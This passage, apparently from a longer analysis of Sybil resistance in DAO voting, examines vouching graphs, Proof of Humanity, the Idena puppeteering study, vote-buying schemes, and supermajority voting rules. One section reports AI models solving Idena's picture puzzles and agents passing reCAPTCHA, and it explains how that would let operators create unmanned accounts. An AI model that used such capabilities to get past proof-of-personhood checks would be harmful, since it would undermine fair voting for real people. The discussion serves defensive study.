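SybilRank puts seeds in every community. Cao and colleagues simulated a network of five honest communities, four of which had only a few links to a central fifth. The ranking was more accurate with ten seeds in each community than with all fifty in the central one. At Tuenti, they found 595 communities and inspected four accounts in each to choose seeds. A company can do this, but a DAO would need someone to decide which communities deserved a seed, and that person would be acting as a certifier.

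New users have a similar problem even if they belong to a large community. *Friend or Faux* (2020) notes that graph methods work only after people have made a reasonable fraction of their connections. At Tuenti, 93 per cent of those who had joined in the previous 30 days had 46 friends or fewer. Both Tuenti trials left the newest accounts out of the ranking to avoid false alarms. If a DAO did the same, newcomers would have to wait before they could vote.

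### BrightID and the limits of vouching

BrightID applied these ideas to a graph that people built specifically to prove they were unique. As Siddarth and colleagues described it in 2020, users recorded connections to people they knew, and newcomers could meet existing members at weekly online gatherings. GroupSybilRank, a program adapted from SybilRank, then scored each user by their position relative to trusted seeds, accounting for the links between groups. Each application could choose its own seeds and scoring method, so one might accept a user whom another rejected. BrightID did not require names or documents, but the graph of connections was public.

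In September 2020, 556 users had a positive score, and Gitcoin planned to accept BrightID by the end of the year. Siddarth and colleagues said that GroupSybilRank was still unproven against several kinds of attack at once. The charity Hedge for Humanity planned to pay every user a dollar a month, partly to encourage attacks that would expose the system's weaknesses.

The same year, Ford described one such attack, which relies on the timing problem that Douceur identified. A man who is verified at a different gathering every week, each time under a new name, has about fifty identities after a year. Everyone who connected with him met a real person, and his identities need no links to each other, so the graph would look much as it did at Renren. A public graph also lets him see which users are close to the seeds. In simulations by Cao and colleagues and by Boshmaf and colleagues, false accounts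 were harder to detect when they had befriended people near the seeds.

Ford thinks vouching can't establish that a person has only one account. Friends can confirm that a woman plays the piano because they have heard her play, but she can hide a second account from them by not mentioning it. He adds that many people have good reasons to keep parts of their lives separate, and that asking friends to report second identities would encourage them to spy on one another.

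Stricter vouching slows honest newcomers as well as attackers. Duniter, a currency project begun in 2013, requires a newcomer to get vouches from five members, who promise to vouch only for people they have met or know well enough to reach through several channels. The newcomer must also be within five links of certain well-connected members. By September 2020, its currency had 2,801 holders, mostly in and around France. Vouches expire, but Ford points out that a patient attacker can renew them for each of his identities.

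### Proof of Humanity: deposits, challenges and jurors

Proof of Humanity, which opened in 2021, added deposits and a jury to vouching. The team behind Kleros, a system for settling disputes on Ethereum, had proposed it the year before. In the design that Siddarth and colleagues describe, an applicant submits a photograph, a short biography and a video of herself, and an existing member backs her with a deposit. Anyone who thinks she is fake or already registered can challenge her before a jury. If the jury agrees, the challenger collects that deposit and the member who vouched for her loses his own place in the register.

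The deposit pays strangers to look for fraud, but to check a register of 10,000 people for duplicates, challengers would have to compare about 50 million pairs of videos. They could use face-recognition software, but that would be much the same as World's iris comparison, except that everyone's face would be public. Challengers can also be paid for challenging an honest applicant with a poor video, if they persuade jurors that she broke the rules.

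The jury has a Sybil problem of its own, which Kleros handles much as token voting does. It draws jurors from people who have staked its token, and those who stake more are more likely to be selected. Wealth therefore affects who decides whether a disputed registration belongs to a real person.

Synthetic video removes much of the protection that the recording offered. Ford warned in 2020 that programs might soon produce videos of people talking that were as convincing as real applicants, and Siddarth and colleagues thought online meetings could work only while such forgeries still looked slightly wrong. Anyone can now generate a short clip of an invented person reading a sentence. The invented face matches nobody in the register, so a search for duplicates finds nothing, and the attacker can use one of his earlier identities to vouch for the new one.

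Deposits would then limit him more than the videos do. Suppose each vouch requires a $100 deposit, and jurors catch one in five of his false applicants. For every five attempts, he gains four identities, loses the one that vouched for the failure, and forfeits $100. That leaves him with three more identities at about $33 each, plus fees and the cost of making videos. A larger deposit would raise this price, but it would also exclude honest people whose friends can't afford to back them. Ford makes the same objection to any scheme that puts a price on links, because such schemes give richer people more votes.

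A register also needs rules, and the people who can change them may disagree or abuse their power. Humanity DAO, a register launched in May 2019, let members vote on new applicants and reached about 640 members. According to its founder, attackers then changed the contract so that joining became prohibitively expensive, and the project closed in January 2020 after repeated attacks. Proof of Humanity split in 2022 over its governance. Anyone enrolled in both halves of a split register can vote twice in an application that accepts both.

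### How an attacker can reinvest his gains

Ford's broadest argument is about systems that randomly assign members to small groups to verify each other. Encointer sends groups of about four to meet in different places at the same time, and Pseudonym Pairs matches people in pairs on video calls. As with pseudonym parties, one person can't attend two meetings at once. But an attacker can hire people to attend for him, and Ford argues that the attacker needs fewer helpers than he has identities.

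Suppose a system of pairs has 9,000 honest members and an attacker with 1,000 identities, a tenth of the total. Members can't attend every time, so the rules require them to attend only half their meetings. In about one in ten of their meetings, his identities will be paired with each other, and the two can confirm each other with nobody present. To reach half, he needs a helper at only four more meetings in ten, or 400 helpers per round. If each identity earns a basic income of $10 a round and each helper costs $12, he takes in $10,000, pays out $4,800 and has $5,200 to spend on more identities.

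As his share grows, more of his identities meet each other. The table continues the calculation with the same 9,000 honest members.

| False identities | Share of all identities | Helpers needed per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 400 |
| 3,000 | 25% | 750 |
| 4,500 | 33% | 750 |
| 6,000 | 40% | 600 |
| 9,000 | 50% | 0 |

According to Ford, hiring costs stop rising at a third of all identities. In this simplified version, they peak slightly earlier and then fall, because meetings between false identities are eventually enough to satisfy the attendance rule. From then on, the attacker can add identities without hiring anyone.

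Larger groups slow this down. In a group of four, an attacker with a tenth of the identities has only about a one in 1,000 chance that a given identity's three companions are all his. But the attendance rule still lets him run two identities for each helper, so he can profit and grow until such groups become common.

The argument fails, as Ford says, if honest membership keeps growing faster than the attacker's identities. If an attacker starts with a tenth of the identities and adds 20 per cent each round while honest membership grows by 25 per cent, his share falls to about 7 per cent after ten rounds. If honest membership grows by only 5 per cent a round instead, his share passes a third in the twelfth round. No community can grow quickly for ever, so growth protects a young system better than a mature one.

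The attack also fails if an identity earns too little to pay for its helpers. In the example, the attacker makes no profit if each helper costs $25 or more. A system that pays no income gives him nothing to reinvest directly, though he may still profit if the votes control a treasury.

Ford extends the argument to Idena, a network whose members all solve picture puzzles at the same time, but it fits less well there. According to Siddarth and colleagues, Idena's members solve puzzles made by other members instead of confirming a partner's presence, and an identity expires if its owner stops taking part. The argument doesn't apply to BrightID, because its users choose whom to meet. An attacker on BrightID has to build up identities one gathering at a time.

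## Verified people whose votes someone else controls

An attacker who can't invent people can still pay real ones to open accounts for him. This happened on a large scale at Idena, the network whose members all solve picture puzzles at the same time. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, in *Compressed to 0*, followed its accounts from the launch in August 2019 to May 2022. They report that programs never passed its tests and that hardly anyone could run more than one account. But by the end, a few operators controlled at least 40 per cent of the accounts.

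### Six puzzles in two minutes

Idena's founders wanted a blockchain on which each person would have one account, one vote and an equal income. A newcomer needs an invitation from a member and must then pass a test that everyone takes at the same time. Each puzzle shows four pictures in two orders, only one of which tells a story, such as somebody mixing flour, frying the dough and ending up with pancakes. Participants have under two minutes to choose the right order for six puzzles.

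The members make the puzzles. Each receives pairs of random words and finds pictures that tell a story connecting them. According to Idena's *FAQ*, the network encrypts the puzzles until the test begins and then gives each one to no more than four people in the timed session. Nobody supplies an answer key. Participants look at another 25 to 30 puzzles in a second, half-hour session, and an answer counts as correct if about two-thirds of the participants agree on it.

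To keep an account, a member has to get 60 per cent right in the timed session, 75 per cent over her last ten timed sessions, and 75 per cent in the long session. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would get the four out of six needed in one timed session about a third of the time, but would get the 45 out of 60 needed over ten sessions only about once in 15,000 attempts.

The test takes place every one to three weeks, less often as the network grows. It starts everywhere at the same time, so a person can't finish it for one account and then take it for another. A few unusually quick people may manage two accounts, or very rarely three, but Ohlhaver and colleagues have only anecdotal evidence of this.

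Idena also tried to stop members from selling their accounts. It locked up 20 per cent of each account's earnings as a stake, which the owner could withdraw only by closing the account. A seller had to give the buyer the account's secret key, but she could keep a copy. If the account had earned $300, she could take the buyer's money, then close the account and collect the $60 stake as well. The buyer would also need somebody to pass the next test for him within three weeks.

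Paying people to take the tests avoids both problems. Idena considered this and argued that it would require a lot of coordination, and that the workers might prefer to open their own accounts. But workers can do that only if they know what the test is for.

### From hired test-takers to pools

In its first 18 months, Idena grew to more than 6,000 accounts. Some were sending their earnings to the same address at the same time, and the money then went to an exchange and never came back. This suggested that one program had their secret keys and was signing for all of them. Altered versions of Idena's software also let people take the test without seeing that their account had a key. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 people who would take the tests, or find others to take them, for payment in local currency.

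An account earned roughly $2 to $14 per test period for about half an hour's work. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate median pay at 72 cents an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, two countries where operators had confirmed hiring people. At those rates, an operator who paid for the half-hour would keep $1.64 of a $2 reward in Indonesia and 91 cents in Russia. These estimates may be too low, because they are median daily incomes divided by eight hours. The study's figure for average earnings in Russia is equivalent to $4.21 an hour. At that wage, a $2 reward would not quite cover the half-hour, but a $14 reward would still leave the operator almost $12.

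Idena tried to warn the test-takers by watermarking the puzzles with its web address. This had little effect, perhaps because many of them couldn't read it or didn't care, and operators could easily replace anyone who left. Discussions with members could also mislead the developers. One participant who asked for improvements to the mobile app in September 2021 later turned out to be an Indonesian operator with more than 1,400 paid accounts.

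In March 2021 Idena decided to make the pools public. Until then, each account needed its own node, a computer that constantly runs the network's software, to earn a full income. Under the new system, delegation, many accounts could share one operator's node, and the public ledger showed which accounts belonged to which pool. The operator received the accounts' spendable earnings and could close the accounts, but did not need their keys. In exchange, the whole pool had a single vote.

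Delegation also made pools cheaper. Suppose a pool has *a* accounts, and each earns *c* from the tests and *m* from helping to run the network. If a test-taker's time costs *t* and a node costs *n*, the operator's profit rises from

*a*(*c* + *m* − *t* − *n*) to *a*(*c* + *m* − *t*) − *n*.

*IIP-5*, a formal proposal for changing Idena, puts the cost of renting a node in 2022 at $7 to $10 a month (midenaio, 2022). At $7, an operator with 500 accounts would save almost $3,500 a month by delegating them all to one node instead of renting one for each. Between June 2021 and May 2022, accounts outside any pool fell from 62 to 27 per cent of the network, while pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22 to 61 per cent.

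### Tracing who held the keys

An honest pool operator no longer needed his members' keys, so Ohlhaver and colleagues looked for signs that operators had them anyway. They manually examined all 31 pools that had ever exceeded 100 accounts. In every one, different accounts had joined or left at the same moment or one right after another, as they would if a single program was signing for them.

When an account closed, its stake usually went to the pool operator. Many accounts had also sent the operator everything they had earned before joining the pool, when he wasn't yet providing them with any service. Most operators kept their members' spendable earnings and sold those earnings on an exchange. A few pools were exceptions, including one in Egypt that returned money to some accounts, though its operator had posted a video of children taking the test.

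Transfers between pools showed that some shared an operator, so 23 entities ran the 31 pools. In May 2022 these entities had at least about 40 per cent of the network's accounts and controlled the distribution of about 48 per cent of its rewards. The three largest, a Russian operator, an Indonesian one and a network of unknown origin, had about 19 per cent of the accounts and 24 per cent of the rewards.

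The true share may have been higher. The study did not trace key access in the 84 pools with 15 to 100 accounts, which made up another 21.5 per cent of the network. Accounts in those pools held an average of 129 coins, compared with 64 in the largest pools and 1,628 in family pools, so many of the operators may also have been selling the rewards as they arrived. Someone who paid for separate nodes could also have controlled many accounts without forming a pool.

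Two of the three researchers have a financial interest in Idena. Mikhail Nikulin founded it, and he and Paula Berman hold its token. Puja Ohlhaver has no financial interest in it and took no payment for the work. The findings are embarrassing for the network, so the token holders are less likely to have exaggerated them, although a founder who had since changed the rules could benefit from showing how bad the old ones were. Other researchers can check the account records on the public ledger, but the private conversations with operators, some of which Idena's team conducted, are harder to verify.

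### Puppets or customers

The study divides people who have lost control of their accounts into two kinds. A strong puppet doesn't know that her account has a secret key, which only the operator has. A semi-strong puppet has seen the key and shares it with an operator, but doesn't understand what it is for. If she found that out in time, she could still move her money to a new account.

The operators said they were saving willing customers the trouble of running a node, maintaining a steady connection and changing tokens into local money. The Russian operator said that some people who had left were coming back. Even after delegation removed the need to share keys for running a node, a customer might have wanted someone else to look after her key, because Idena could not reset it if she lost it. The pattern of payments on the ledger would look the same whether or not the operators' account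 was true.

Ohlhaver and colleagues find this explanation less plausible. If thousands of people had knowingly hired someone to look after their keys, there should have been some advertising and at least a few complaints or lawsuits from customers who didn't get their money. The researchers found none, though they did not search the community's chat channels systematically. But operators complained openly that people had taken funds the operators considered their own. Two operators with about 14 per cent of all accounts confirmed that they paid people to take the tests.

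The absence of complaints and public advertising is weak evidence on its own. Test-takers who had never heard of Idena wouldn't complain on its forum, but neither would those who were satisfied, and pools could recruit locally without advertising publicly. The admissions are stronger evidence, but they cover only about a third of the accounts in the 31 pools. Nobody surveyed the test-takers, so the study can't establish how many understood the arrangement.

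An operator who holds a customer's key can vote with her account whether or not she knowingly gave him the key, so her understanding matters less for the security of the vote. If she knows what she agreed to, she may be able to hold him to account, as a DAO's token holders can with a delegate. But if he has the only key, she can't take the vote back without his help.

The study describes puppeteering as a "de facto" Sybil attack because real people act like programs run by one operator. It also argues that control can't be separated from the information people rely on, since an operator gains control by knowing more than the people he hires. But relying on someone else's information and losing control of one's vote need different remedies. A good argument might change the mind of a member who always follows her neighbour's advice, and she can then vote differently, whereas a strong puppet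 has no way to cast her vote, however well informed she is.

### One vote for each pool

Idena's rule of one vote per pool protected the network from its largest pool operators. The table gives the shares for 7 May 2022. The figures for small pools are calculated from the other figures.

| Type of account | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 27% | 18% | 89% |
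| In a pool of up to 15 | about 12% | about 12% | about 9% |
| In a larger pool | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

Under the rule, a pool of 500 accounts had the same vote as a single person running her own node. Otherwise, the operators of larger pools could have outvoted everyone else by acting together.

The rule worked because operators cared more about money than about votes. They could have kept their accounts out of pools and voted with each one, but they would have had to pay for all the nodes. At $7 per node, 500 votes would have cost an extra $3,500 a month. That is a lot for a business earning a few dollars per account, but little for someone trying to take over a treasury worth millions. The same discount would probably not protect a rich DAO, because its attackers would have good reason to stay hidden.

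Operators of large pools could also regain many votes at once by taking their accounts out of the pool just before a vote. Zen (February 2022) warned of this in *IIP-3* and proposed restricting the votes of accounts that had just left a pool. The resulting rule restricted them for three test periods. Ohlhaver and colleagues saw no operator attempt such an attack.

The discount also penalized honest people who shared a node. A family of four in one pool shared one vote, even if each member had their own key and opinion. By October 2022 more people were forming such pools, so *IIP-8* (Zen, 2022) proposed adjusting the discount.

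### What solo members changed

Idena's voters approve a new rule by installing the software that contains it. In 2022 the solo majority voted to tie more of the income to the money members had locked in their accounts, known as their stake. The first change, *IIP-4* (midenaio, 2022), divided one reward fund among accounts in proportion to each account's stake raised to the power of 0.9. The July proposal extended this formula to the income from running the network. The size of a stake had no effect on an account's vote.

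The aim was to make solo accounts more profitable compared with pools whose operators sold their rewards immediately. A large operator could still earn as much as before, but only by locking up money in every account. A semi-strong puppet who learned what her key was for could then close her account and take the money.

The exponent gives small stakes a higher return per coin, which encourages large holders to split their money. A stake of 10,000 coins counts as 3,981, while a hundred stakes of 100 count as about 6,310. An operator with a hundred puppets earns about 58 per cent more than someone with the same money in one account. With the square root used in quadratic voting, he would earn ten times as much. The proposal acknowledges that pools would gain by spreading their money, but argues that larger stakes in every account would make accounts harder to buy.

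midenaio simulated the July change using data from one test period and estimated that the income of 618 people running their own nodes would rise from 28,282 coins to 110,085. The income of the 38 pools with more than 50 accounts would fall from 240,810 to 163,868. But the gains would go mainly to people with money. The three solo members with the largest stakes would receive an average of 3,655 coins each, compared with 44 for those with the smallest. Idena had kept votes separate from wealth but had given up on equal income.

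Two of the three largest networks later shut down, the one of unknown origin after the July change and the Indonesian one after two further changes. The new rules may have driven them out, but the token's price had also been falling, and at a low enough price the rewards no longer covered the cost of hiring test-takers. When the July change was proposed, some 40 large pools still held about 8,000 of all 11,000 accounts, so the first change had not broken them up.

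People also exploited the new rewards. In June 2023, *IIP-12* (midenaio, 2023) described newcomers who sought out members with large stakes because their invitations came with bigger rewards. These newcomers took the tests until they could withdraw the money, then closed their accounts and looked for another invitation. *IIP-12* proposed locking the rewards for ten test periods.

A profile of Idena on Karma, a platform for blockchain projects, calls its identities "puppet-resistant" because of the repeated tests and the new staking rules. The tests were already in place when the operators took over 40 per cent of the accounts. Staking makes it more expensive to hold many keys, but it can't show who controls them.

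### Buying a World ID

World ID has had a simpler version of the problem, in which people sell their accounts outright. In May 2023, according to press reports cited by Ohlhaver and colleagues, sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites were offering verified accounts from Cambodia and Kenya. According to another report, the price at one point was $30. These reports don't establish how many accounts were sold, but they show that a market can form even around a credential that requires an eye scan. Once a person had enrolled, a buyer could use the account with her key and didn't need her iris.

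One of World's two planned countermeasures was to let people return to an Orb and have their World ID reissued, which would cancel the old credential. A seller could then take the money and cancel the credential she had sold, so buyers would have less reason to trust her. As far as Ohlhaver and colleagues knew, World had not introduced reissuance by the end of 2023, but its 2026 redesign lets holders replace or cancel their keys. The deterrent works only if buyers believe that sellers can and will cancel, and someone who enrolled for a payment and lives far from an Orb may never go back.

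The other countermeasure was a face check on the phone, so that only the enrolled person could use the credential. World's white paper warned that a user's phone isn't fully trustworthy, because someone could alter the program or feed it false camera images. Even a perfect check would establish only that the right person was in front of the phone, so a buyer could still pay her a small sum each time he needed her face, as Idena's operators paid their test-takers.

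Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that puppeteering tends to replace account sales once a system has made sales difficult. They suggest that an active market in accounts may be a sign of weak protection, and that worse problems may follow. Idena, the only case they examine in detail, had a stake to deter sales from the beginning, so there is no earlier period without one to compare. But their argument is economically plausible, because an operator who can't safely buy an account can hire its owner for half an hour at a time, and the profit grows with the income or voting power attached to each account.

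### Secret ballots and locked keys

Most blockchain votes are public, so a vote buyer can check how the voter voted, which he couldn't do with a secret ballot. Encrypting the votes prevents this check, but it doesn't help if the voter has handed over her key, because the buyer can then cast the vote himself.

A receipt-free voting system prevents people from proving how they voted. Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI), which Buterin proposed in 2019, does this by letting voters replace their keys in secret. Each voter encrypts her messages so that only a coordinator can read them. She can send a vote or an instruction to replace her key, and the coordinator ignores any later vote signed with the old key. At the end, he publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that he counted the valid votes correctly.

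Suppose Boris, who sold his login in the housing cooperative, had used such a system. He could secretly replace his key and then show the builder a yes vote signed with the old one. The coordinator would discard that vote, but the builder wouldn't know. If Boris sold the key itself, the builder still couldn't be sure it worked. Since any seller could cheat him this way, the builder would have little reason to pay.

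Buterin's proposal added a deposit that anyone with a voter's key could take. This discourages key sharing in much the same way as Idena's stake, which operators got around by controlling the keys themselves. MACI protects only a voter who has her own key, knows that she can replace it and wants to deceive the buyer. A strong puppet can't use this protection because the operator has had her key from the start. The coordinator is another weak point because he can read the votes and could tell a buyer which voters had kept their promises, though he can't falsify the count.

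A voter can also sell her vote without handing over her key. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) describes doing this with an encumbered key, which she can use only within agreed limits. A program creates the key inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can keep secrets even from the computer's owner. The program lets the buyer use the key for the agreed vote and the seller use it for everything else, so he can be certain of the vote while she keeps control of her money. This is like renting out a token's vote, except that the arrangement can be invisible to everyone else.

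A Dark DAO is an organization that buys votes through secret arrangements of this kind. *DAO Decentralization* finds that existing hardware is good enough to build one. In principle, a group of computers could instead share a key that none of them could use alone, but that is less practical. Either method removes the distrust between buyer and seller that Idena and MACI rely on. The program can prevent the seller from closing her account and leaving with the stake, or from replacing her key to secretly cancel a vote she has sold.

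Researchers have responded with proofs of complete knowledge, in which a voter proves that she has unrestricted access to her key before she votes. A voter who can sign anything can't make an enforceable promise to sign only one thing. This works against an encumbered key, but as Ohlhaver and colleagues point out, the proof shows only that somebody has free use of the key. An operator who holds 500 ordinary keys could pass the test 500 times.

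### AI models and the picture puzzles

Idena's operators needed people because programs couldn't solve the puzzles. Idena argued that machines would keep failing because the puzzles require common sense. Its example of such a task was the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Language models have since come close to human scores on it. In 2022 Idena added noise to its pictures to confuse image-recognition programs, and it has offered a reward for an open-source program that solves the puzzles.

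In tests published in 2025, the best single model chose the right order in about 78 per cent of Idena's puzzles, compared with about 95 per cent for people. Combining the answers of 15 models raised the score to about 85 per cent. The difference between the two machine scores matters a great deal because a new Idena account needs three successful tests in a row to become a full voting member. The table gives the chance of passing both sessions three times, assuming 28 puzzles in each long session and independent answers. It leaves out the ten-test average.

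| Puzzles answered correctly | Chance of passing one full test | Chance of passing three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 65% | 27% |
| 85% | 91% | 74% |
| 95% | over 99% | 99% |

Models have improved since those tests, so a current one may well score higher. An operator who could rely on it would no longer have to recruit or pay anyone, and could open as many accounts as he had invitations for. Idena's test would then not even show that each account had a person behind it. The two-minute limit favors the attacker, who can run many copies of a model at once, while a slow human has to hurry.

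Results on other human tests have been uneven. In *Guilty until proven human*, Agrawal tested three AI agents from 2025 on Google's reCAPTCHA, in which users select the squares of a grid that contain a certain object. When each square held a separate picture, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 56 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 47 per cent and GPT-5 passed 23 per cent. When one object stretched across several squares, none passed more than 2 per cent of the time. These models are more than a year old, and the agents had to operate the page as well as recognize the objects, so a program built for the purpose might do better today. An article from the United Nations University argues that tasks easy for humans and impossible for machines are disappearing.

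Idena could make its puzzles harder or require higher scores, but that would also exclude more people. Idena already acknowledges that people who can't solve picture puzzles because of a disability can't become members.

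## Voting rules that expect some false or coordinated voters

No screening method has kept out every false voter, and a few false votes can decide a close contest. Some researchers therefore assume that some share of voters are false and look for a voting rule that limits the damage. Such a rule can work if somebody knows roughly how many votes are false, even if nobody knows which ones.

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, account for false voters by giving the status quo a special position. They call a rule safe if false voters can't change the status quo against the will of the majority of genuine voters. They call it live if genuine voters can still change the status quo when every false voter opposes them. It is easy to get one property without the other. A rule that never changes anything is safe but not live, and a simple majority is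 live but not safe as long as genuine voters outnumber false ones.

An earlier result by Vincent Conitzer and others shows why these rules need a default. The only rule that treats all options equally and never rewards creating false identities is to adopt an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise pick a winner at random.

### The size of the supermajority

Let σ be the share of all votes that are false. In the worst case for safety, every false voter supports the proposal. A majority of the genuine voters is more than half of the remaining 1 − σ, so the proposal needs more than

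σ + (1 − σ)/2 = (1 + σ)/2

of all votes before anyone can be sure that most genuine voters want it. This is half the votes plus half the share of false voters.

Suppose a club has 1,000 accounts, 100 of them false, and everyone votes. Under a simple majority, 501 votes would pass a motion, even if only 401 of the 900 genuine members supported it. The lowest safe threshold is 551, because even if all 100 false accounts vote yes, the other 451 votes are a majority of the genuine members.

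In the worst case for liveness, the false accounts all vote no, so 61 per cent of genuine members have to vote yes to supply the 551 votes. The table gives the same calculation for other shares.

| Share of false voters | Share of all votes needed | Share of genuine voters needed if all false voters oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | over 50% | over 50% |
| 5% | over 52.5% | over 55% |
| 10% | over 55% | over 61% |
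| 20% | over 60% | over 75% |
| 30% | over 65% | over 93% |
| 33⅓% | over 66⅔% | impossible |

When a third of the voters are false, a proposal needs more than two-thirds of the votes to pass. Genuine voters have exactly two-thirds, so the false voters can block any change. A lower threshold would stop them from blocking changes but let them force changes through. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) proved in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* that no other rule avoids this tradeoff.

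The calculation also covers votes that real people have sold or handed over, because it doesn't matter why a vote fails to express a member's own view. At Idena, a few operators controlled at least 40 per cent of the accounts. If every account had carried a full vote, those operators could have blocked every proposal under a safe rule.

### Estimating the share of false voters

Setting the threshold requires an estimate of σ. Shahaf and colleagues suggest drawing voters at random, checking whether each one is genuine, and adding a margin for error. If a club checks 200 accounts and finds 20 false, its estimate is 10 per cent. A margin of two standard errors adds about four percentage points to that estimate, which raises the threshold from 55 to 57 per cent.

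An estimate that is too low makes the rule unsafe. If the club sets its threshold at 55 per cent but 200 of its 1,000 accounts are false, a motion can pass with the support of only 351 of the 800 genuine members. Gitcoin's two estimates for its twelfth round, 16.4 and 26.3 per cent, suggest errors of this size are likely. They would have led to thresholds of 58.2 and 63.2 per cent.

Sampling also works only if the checker can recognize a false voter. Shahaf and colleagues give the example of looking at a voter's Facebook profile, but Idena's paid test-takers were real people and might have had ordinary profiles. An attacker could also add most of his accounts after the check.

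### The cost of favouring the status quo

A voting rule that is safe against false accounts also makes change harder, even when nobody attacks. In the club with 100 false accounts, 350 of the 900 genuine members can block a motion if the false accounts vote with them. If the club has overestimated the number of false accounts and all its members are genuine, a motion that 54 per cent of them support still fails.

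In *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) defend the special position of the status quo for reasons unrelated to false voters. If a government asks the public to choose only among new sites for a hospital, it has already decided that the hospital will move. Shapiro and Talmon argue that voters should always be able to choose the present site.

They also cite an example with nine voters. Four put option *c* first, three put *a* first and two put *b* first, and everyone ranks the status quo second. Option *c* wins if the option with the most first choices is chosen, although five of the nine voters prefer the status quo to *c*.

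This is a good argument for putting the status quo on the ballot, but a weaker one for giving it extra votes. An attacker sometimes wants the voters to do nothing. If a lending DAO discovers a flaw in its contracts, someone who plans to exploit it needs only to delay the repair. The default can also depend on how an earlier decision was worded. A grant that renews automatically survives unless a supermajority ends it, while one that expires each year needs a supermajority to continue.

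The bias is milder when members are choosing a number. Suppose a club with seven accounts, two of them false, charges dues of €10. The five genuine members want €9, €10, €12, €14 and €20, so their median is €12. If the false accounts both vote for €100, the median of all seven votes rises to €14. Because this is above the present dues, Shahaf and colleagues' rule removes the two highest votes and takes the median again, which gives €12. But if the false accounts both vote for zero, the median of all seven is €10, and the dues stay where they are although most genuine members want to raise them.

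With three or more options, a bonus for the status quo may not be enough. Suppose 25 of 100 voters are false, 40 genuine voters want one plan and 35 want another. If the false voters join the 35, the less popular plan leads 60 to 40. To stop it, the club would have to give the status quo at least 60 extra votes, but then the false voters could block a plan that all 75 genuine voters supported. Meir and colleagues show that a supermajority works better. With a quarter of the voters false, a plan needs more than 62.5 per cent of the votes, so neither plan passes and the status quo remains.

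### When genuine voters stay at home

So far, everyone has voted. An attacker can make all his accounts vote, while many genuine members won't bother. Let μ be the genuine members who abstain, as a share of all accounts. If the abstainers might all be opponents, a proposal still needs yes votes from more than (1 + σ)/2 of all accounts, including those that didn't vote. Only 1 − σ − μ of the accounts belong to genuine members who vote, so they can pass a proposal on their own only if

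1 − σ − μ > (1 + σ)/2, or 3σ + 2μ < 1.

If 100 of the club's 1,000 accounts are false and 300 genuine members are absent, a motion needs 551 yes votes from the 700 accounts that vote. The club can set this threshold by adding 400 imaginary votes for the status quo, so that 551 yes votes beat the 149 no votes and 400 imaginary votes combined. If the false accounts oppose the motion, 551 of the 600 genuine members who vote have to support it. Once 350 genuine members are absent, the remaining 550 can't pass any motion the false accounts oppose.

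Meir and colleagues get a better result if the genuine members who vote are a random sample of all genuine members. The condition is then 3σ + μ < 1, so false voters must make up less than a third of those who vote. In a participatory budgeting programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 7.5 per cent of about 64,000 eligible people took part. Even if those 4,800 people were perfectly representative, 2,400 false voters would have been enough to block any change under a safe rule.

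Abstention in a contested vote is probably not random. The attackers at Build Finance succeeded on the second attempt because nobody noticed the proposal, and Compound's attackers held back most of their votes until the last 34 minutes. In both cases, the people who did not vote were more likely to be opponents.

### Delegation

Delegation could make up for low turnout. If a member who would not have voted gives her vote to someone who agrees with her, the result is the same as if she had voted. Meir and colleagues assume that each absent member delegates to the active voter whose position is closest to hers. Under that assumption, on a yes-or-no question with at least one active voter on each side, genuine members can keep both safety and liveness as long as false voters are less than a third of the total.

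Gersbach, Schneider and Shahkar (2024), in *Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains*, reach a much less favourable conclusion because they assume that delegators know nothing about the people they choose. Each delegator picks an account at random, and an account with one token is as likely to be chosen as one with a million. Each voter independently favours the more popular option with probability *p* greater than one half.

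Random delegation can help or harm, depending on how votes are distributed beforehand. Suppose each voter favours the more popular option with probability *p* = 0.6. With 101 voters of equal weight, that option wins about 98 per cent of the time. If one voter has more than half the weight, it wins only 60 per cent of the time, because that voter decides the result. Delegation therefore tends to harm a group of equals, by making some more powerful than others, and to help a group with one dominant member, by spreading votes around. Gersbach and colleagues simulated 400 groups of ten voters and found that the more popular option did better the more evenly votes were distributed.

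Under token voting, a holder gains no votes by splitting his tokens among several accounts. But if delegators choose accounts at random, each false account gives him another chance of being chosen. If there are 50 honest accounts and an attacker opens 950, he can expect 95 per cent of the delegated votes. With enough accounts and enough delegators, he decides the vote alone. Gersbach and colleagues argue this informally, without proving it, and conclude that a blockchain that can't keep out false accounts should prohibit delegation.

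That advice is too broad for most DAOs. Their delegates are usually known, at least by a pseudonym, and few holders would delegate to one of 950 accounts they had never heard of. The argument applies better where software assigns delegates at random or where holders pick from a long list without reading it. But an attacker doesn't need 950 accounts if he can build up five delegates with separate names, writing styles and voting records. The model also understates the harm by treating the attacker as an ordinary voter who favours the more popular option with probability *p*, when a real attacker knows which result he wants.

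Gersbach and colleagues list several ways to keep out false accounts, including snapshots and holding periods. Project Catalyst, a funding programme on the Cardano blockchain, has explored a less familiar method, in which wallets register before it reveals the exact voting rules. An attacker then can't be sure that extra wallets will help. But honest voters can't judge the rules in advance either, and Shahaf and colleagues consider it essential that voters understand how their votes will count.

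### Discounting donors and voters who agree

Another approach gives less weight to people who behave alike. Idena did this by giving each pool one vote, but operators could avoid the discount by keeping their accounts out of pools. Quadratic funding can instead use the donations themselves as evidence of who behaves alike.

In the ordinary formula, a project's claim on the matching fund is the sum of 2√(dᵢdⱼ) over all pairs of its donors, where dᵢ and dⱼ are the two donations. Pairwise-bounded quadratic funding, which Buterin proposed in 2019, multiplies each pair's contribution by

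M / (M + sᵢⱼ).

Here sᵢⱼ is the sum of √(dᵢdⱼ) over every project that both donors support, and M is a number the organizers choose. As two donors give more to the same projects, each further donation they have in common adds less. However much a pair gives, it can add at most 2M to the combined claims of all projects.

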